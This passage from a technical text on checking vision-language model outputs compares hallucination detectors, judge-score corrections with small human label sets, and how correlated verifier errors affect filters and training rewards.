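A remedy can lower p₂, the rate at which the tool accepts false claims, or ρ, the correlation between the tool's errors and the policy's, or both. If the tool can't report a defect, the developer needs a tool with a different kind of output, such as the checker that Zhu and colleagues trained to flag malformed letters or the ArtifactReward score of Hong and colleagues. Two obvious ways to lower ρ have had modest results. Taking the verifier from another model family changed the rate of shared errors by a percentage point or less in most of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues. Mixing two vision encoders fixed only some of CLIP's blind spots.

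### Two detectors that have to agree

SENTINEL, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses two detectors and abstains when they disagree. It builds training pairs for LLaVA-1.5 as follows:

1. The policy writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description, stopping at the full stop.
2. A parser extracts the nouns, and a filter removes those that don't name concrete things, such as feelings.
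3. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World check the remaining objects, and the program pairs a sentence they confirm (positive) with one they contradict (negative).
4. The program adds the positive sentence to the description, and the policy continues from there.

Training then minimises a preference loss. For an input x (the photograph, the request and the description so far), a positive sentence y⁺ and a negative sentence y⁻, it is

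L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the positive sentence becomes more likely relative to the negative one.

With 8,600 pairs, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench, a test that compares descriptions with COCO's labels. Scores on general questions about images stayed level or rose. Peng and colleagues also compared different sources of labels:

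| Detector that supplied the labels | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World | 6.6% |

The drop from 12.3% to 6.6% suggests that the last two detectors' errors differ to a useful degree, since two detectors with identical errors would have produced the same labels together as either one alone. Abstaining on disputed objects also matters. In a separate comparison, the rate was 4.3% when the program dropped them, 8.3% when it counted them as hallucinated, and 10.3% when it counted them as factual.

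The value of agreement between the detectors depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose a policy mentions 1,000 objects, 800 that are in the pictures and 200 that are not, and each detector misjudges 15% of each group.

| | One detector | Two, independent errors | Two, error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed objects that are absent | 4.2% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Rejected objects that are present | 41% | 11% | 30% |
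| Objects dropped | 0 | 255 | 128 |

The correlated pair drops half as many objects, which a developer could mistake for a sign of quality, but its labels are much worse. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World both trained on Objects365, Flickr30k and photographs from Visual Genome. SENTINEL's images and some of LLaVA-1.5's training data also come from Visual Genome. The detectors may therefore be more accurate on these images than on new ones, and all three models could have learned the same labelling habit from Visual Genome's annotators. Cross-checking lowers the labels' error rate, but it can't remove a mistake that the policy and both detectors make.

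Using two detectors instead of one can make labels less accurate for rare objects. Suppose each detector finds an object, when it is present, with probability a. With one detector, the odds of a correct label are a:(1 − a). If two detectors err independently and the program drops mentions on which they disagree, the odds are a²:(1 − a)². For a common object with a = 0.9, the odds improve from 9:1 to 81:1. For a rare object with a = 0.3, they worsen from 3:7 to 9:49. The program drops 42% of the correct mentions of this rare object, confirms 9% and labels the other 49% as hallucinations.

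Object HalBench would not reveal this harm because it covers only COCO's object types and counts only false mentions. A developer can limit the harm by testing each detector on photographs known to contain a given object, and excluding that object's name from training if the detector finds the object less than half the time.

### Adding a different kind of evidence

*CutPaste&Find* (2025) describes a checker that combines a detector, a question-answering model and a store of reference pictures. A parser splits a caption into objects, attributes and relations, and Grounding DINO looks for each object. If it doesn't find one, the program queries BLIP-2, an older VLM, about whether the object is in the image. BLIP-2 also answers questions about attributes and relations, such as whether the man is wearing the hat. As a second check on these, CLIP compares the picture with examples cut from Visual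 Genome.

Even correct matches often get low similarity scores, so the program divides each score by the highest similarity among the stored examples themselves. This keeps a kind of object from failing just because its examples vary a lot.

The order of the checks determines which errors they can correct. BLIP-2 checks an object only when the detector has not found it, so it can correct a false rejection but not a false acceptance. If the detector accepts 85% of present objects and 10% of absent ones, and BLIP-2 accepts 80% of the remaining present objects and 10% of the remaining absent ones, together they accept 97% of present objects but also 19% of absent ones.

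On the full version of POPE, the published precision and recall imply that the checker accepted 25% of absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, and 8% to 14% of other absent objects. It rejected 13% of the objects that POPE lists as present, although some of those labels are wrong. The paper doesn't test the system with individual checks removed, so we can't tell what each one contributes.

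Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did run such tests. They use one detector, OWL-ViT, and give it four wordings for each object, such as "bench" and "a photo of bench". The program computes two scores:

- The semantic score is the average confidence of the best box for each wording.
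- The spatial score is high if the four best boxes overlap closely and each clearly beats the runner-up for its wording.

The final score S is the square root of their product, so a low value for either one pulls it down. For a yes-or-no question, the program adds λ(S − τ) to the policy's preference for "yes" over "no", where τ is a threshold and λ sets the detector's weight. It deletes low-scoring objects from descriptions.

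The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on a hard variant of POPE and on descriptions of 500 COCO photographs.

| Evidence used | Questions answered correctly | Hallucinated share of object mentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 13.8% |
| Detector, one wording | 80.2% | – |
| Detector, average of four wordings | 80.5% | 8.8% |
| Spatial score only | 81.2% | 8.8% |
| Semantic and spatial scores | 82.0% | 8.2% |
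| Same number of deletions, chosen at random | – | 12.5% |

More than half of the gain on questions came from simply using a detector. Averaging over four wordings added 0.3 points, and adding the spatial score to that average added another 1.5. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the spatial scores among the test items, the scores no longer separated present from absent objects, so the original scores carry information about the individual picture.

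The method also removes correct content. Of the 464 claims it deleted from the descriptions, 373 were hallucinations and 38 were ambiguous, so at least 53 of the deleted objects were really there. On POPE's easiest variant, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

Ren and colleagues describe the detector as independent evidence, but OWL-ViT and LLaVA-1.5 both build on CLIP. Checking agreement between wordings can expose a response that depends on one phrase or moves around the picture, but not a consistent mistake. If OWL-ViT mistakes a scooter for a motorcycle, all four wordings will probably lead to the same box around the scooter, and the spatial score will be high. The method mainly reduces the tool's errors, and the tests don't show that it makes those errors less correlated with the policy's.

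### Training the tool on a stronger model's verdicts

A developer can also improve the detector itself. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2026) presents VALOR, a system that answers spatial questions by writing short programs. The programs call Grounding DINO to find objects, and many wrong answers start with a wrong bounding box. In one example, the detector labels baseball caps as helmets.

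To retrain the detector without human labels, they turn another model's verdicts into training data:

1. They collect the object names that the programs search for and run Grounding DINO with its confidence threshold lowered to 0.2, so that it proposes far too many boxes.
2. GPT-5-mini sees the image with numbered boxes and removes those that don't match their names or fit badly.
3. It checks each remaining box again on an enlarged crop.
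4. It looks at the whole image once more and removes duplicates.

The remaining 30,826 boxes on 7,373 images become the training labels. In a hand check of 100 samples, the labels scored 45% after the first round of filtering, 50% after the crops and 75% after duplicates were removed. Marsili and Gkioxari call this score precision, but their formula also counts missed objects as errors, so it is stricter than standard precision.

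The next table compares the system before and after the detector's training, with the same programs.

| Benchmark | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 67.6% | 75.9% |
| RoboSpatial (spatial relations) | 61.8% | 69.5% |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 70.3% | 75.6% |
| GQA (general questions) | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Omni3D-Bench (sizes and distances) | 43.9% | 44.0% |

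Average precision on COCO rose from 48.4 to 48.7, so the detector kept its general ability. The gains show a lower error rate, but error correlation depends on which mistakes remain.

Objects that Grounding DINO doesn't propose even at the low threshold can't enter the training data, because GPT-5-mini only removes boxes. The image encoder also stayed frozen, so any blind spot in it remains. False detections that both models share stay in the training data, as they do in YOLO-World's filtered labels. GPT-5-mini also discards some good boxes, mostly for small objects or similar objects that overlap, such as people in a crowd, and the detector may learn to miss those.

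A detector trained this way should therefore make fewer mistakes of its own and more of GPT-5-mini's. That is worthwhile if the policy is unrelated to GPT-5-mini. If the policy is GPT-5-mini, or learned from its output, the training could raise ρ while lowering p₂. VALOR already uses GPT-5-mini to answer the programs' questions about colour and other attributes, and to judge the answers on GQA. The other benchmarks in the table don't use it as a judge.

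### What a small set of human labels can correct

Human labels are the best protection against mistakes that networks share, but few developers can afford one for every output. They can still use a small labelled sample to correct a verifier's average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction that Cai and colleagues apply to single rewards, with the share of outputs passed in place of the reward: (share passed − FP)/(1 − FP − FN). FP is the share of wrong outputs the verifier passes, and FN is the share of right outputs it rejects. Suppose a detector passes 74% of a generator's pictures, and in a labelled sample it passes 30% of the wrong pictures and rejects 15% of the right ones. The corrected score is (0.74 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.15), or 80%.

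The labelled pictures have to come from the generator under test. If the developer took them from another generator, and the detector accepted only 10% of that generator's mistakes, the corrected score would be 85%, with the five extra points coming entirely from shared errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem when several models share one labelled sample, and adds that small samples make the correction unstable. A verifier can also be reliable on common objects and poor on rare ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that treats such groups separately.

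Another method is to estimate the verifier's bias directly. Suppose the verifier passes 75% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 200 and accept 158 of them (79%), while the verifier passes 146 (73%). The verifier's pass rate is 6 points too low on the labelled sample, so the corrected score for the 10,000 outputs is 81%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much labelling such methods can save. Let r be the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the human labels. With an unlimited supply of verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, n labels are worth as much as

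n/(1 − r²)

labels without a verifier. In the example of the detector that passes 74% of pictures, r² is 0.25, so 200 labels do the work of about 267.

When a verifier is no more accurate than the model it grades, r² can't exceed one half, so the verifier saves at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it supplies. In experiments with language models, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

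GenEval falls well within this limit for current generators. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low, so it graded at most 82.3% of the pictures correctly. Even if it flagged every mistake, r² would be only 0.23, so a developer using GenEval to measure this generator would still need at least 77% of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still score a model 5 points too high or too low. If it agrees that often on each of two models, its ranking of them is certain to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points.

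These corrections fix an average but leave each verdict unchanged, so they don't improve a filter or a reward. For those uses, the developer has to use the labels to find or remove individual mistakes. Disagreement between tools can't reveal an error they all share, so part of the labelling budget should go to a random sample of the outputs that every tool approved.

### Scenes that a program composed

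A program that composes a scene can also produce the answer key for questions about it. RoboSpatial, a 2025 benchmark that Marsili and Gkioxari use, comes close to this. A program uses 3D scans of rooms and tabletops to generate questions, such as whether a mug is to the left of a laptop. The positions in the scan determine the answers, so the key doesn't depend on a detector's output for the photograph. This method suits tests of position and distance.

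A scan records the shapes and positions of objects but not their names, so a person or a program still has to label them. Fully artificial scenes avoid this because the program that generates them takes each object from a labeled library. They also let a developer vary one thing at a time, such as the number of cups or how much of a fork is hidden, and see where the policy and the tool begin to fail together.

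Success on artificial scenes may not carry over to photographs. Marsili and Gkioxari report results for ViGoRL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the synthetic dataset SAT-2. It scored higher than the original model on RoboSpatial (64.9% versus 60.1%), but lower on CountBenchQA (74.5% versus 82.5%) and on the 100 questions from Omni3D-Bench (13.2% versus 20.7%). The training method may also have contributed to these losses.

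Composed scenes also leave out the cases where developers most need a check. An object library lacks many rare objects, probably including the night snake. Its 3D model of a tennis racket is well formed, so a scene built with it can't show whether a detector would accept the warped rackets that image generators draw. A program can add defects, as Zhu and colleagues did by deleting strokes from Chinese characters, but someone has to think of each kind of defect first.

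### Choosing between a more accurate and a less related tool

Suppose a developer can afford one of two detectors. Tool A accepts 5% of false claims, and its errors have a correlation of 0.35 with the policy's. Tool B accepts 10%, with a correlation of 0.10. The formula at the start of the section gives the share of the policy's mistakes that each would accept, if the correlations stay the same as the policy improves:

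| Policy's error rate | Tool A (more accurate) | Tool B (less related) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 10% | 28% | 19% |
| 2% | 58% | 31% |

The tools are about equal against a weak policy, but the correlation matters more as the policy improves. At an error rate of 10%, tool A would be the better choice only if its correlation were below about 0.21.

The developer doesn't need to estimate ρ, because they can directly measure the share of mistakes the verifier accepts. The following procedure uses invented numbers for a policy that is wrong 10% of the time.

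The first step is to rule out tools that can't report the defect, by testing each one on a few dozen clear examples of the mistakes that matter. A tool that accepts every example is no use for catching those mistakes, however accurate it is elsewhere.

**2. Labelling the policy's own outputs**

At a 10% error rate, about 2,000 labelled outputs yield 200 mistakes. Both tools should grade the same outputs, because a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose tool A accepts 56 of the mistakes and tool B accepts 38, including 20 that both accept. Tool A's acceptance rate is then 9 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 16, so tool B probably catches more mistakes.

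**3. The next step is to count the correct outputs that each tool rejects.** For example, tool A might accept 95% of correct outputs and tool B 85%, so they reject 5% and 15%. As before, common and rare objects need separate counts.

**4. Choose for the intended use.** The next table starts from 900 right outputs and 100 mistakes. It also includes the option of requiring both tools to accept, assuming that they reject right outputs independently. The last row applies the simple selection model from the discussion of training and assumes that the tool accepts the same mistakes every time and always rejects the others.

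| | Tool A | Tool B | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 | 765 | 727 |
| Mistakes accepted | 28 | 19 | 10 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of the policy's outputs that are wrong after 20 rounds of training | 8% | 35% | 44% |

For a filter that runs once, tool B is better than tool A, and requiring both is better still if the developer can accept losing more right outputs. For a reward, tool A is best, followed by tool B and then requiring both. Tool A lets more mistakes through at first, but it rejects few right outputs, so the share of those mistakes grows little in each round. Real training won't follow these percentages, but a developer who picks a reward only by the mistakes it catches could easily pick the wrong tool.

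**5. Comparing the tools again when the policy changes** Training mainly removes the mistakes that the chosen tool catches, so the tool that did worse in the first comparison may now catch more of the remaining ones.
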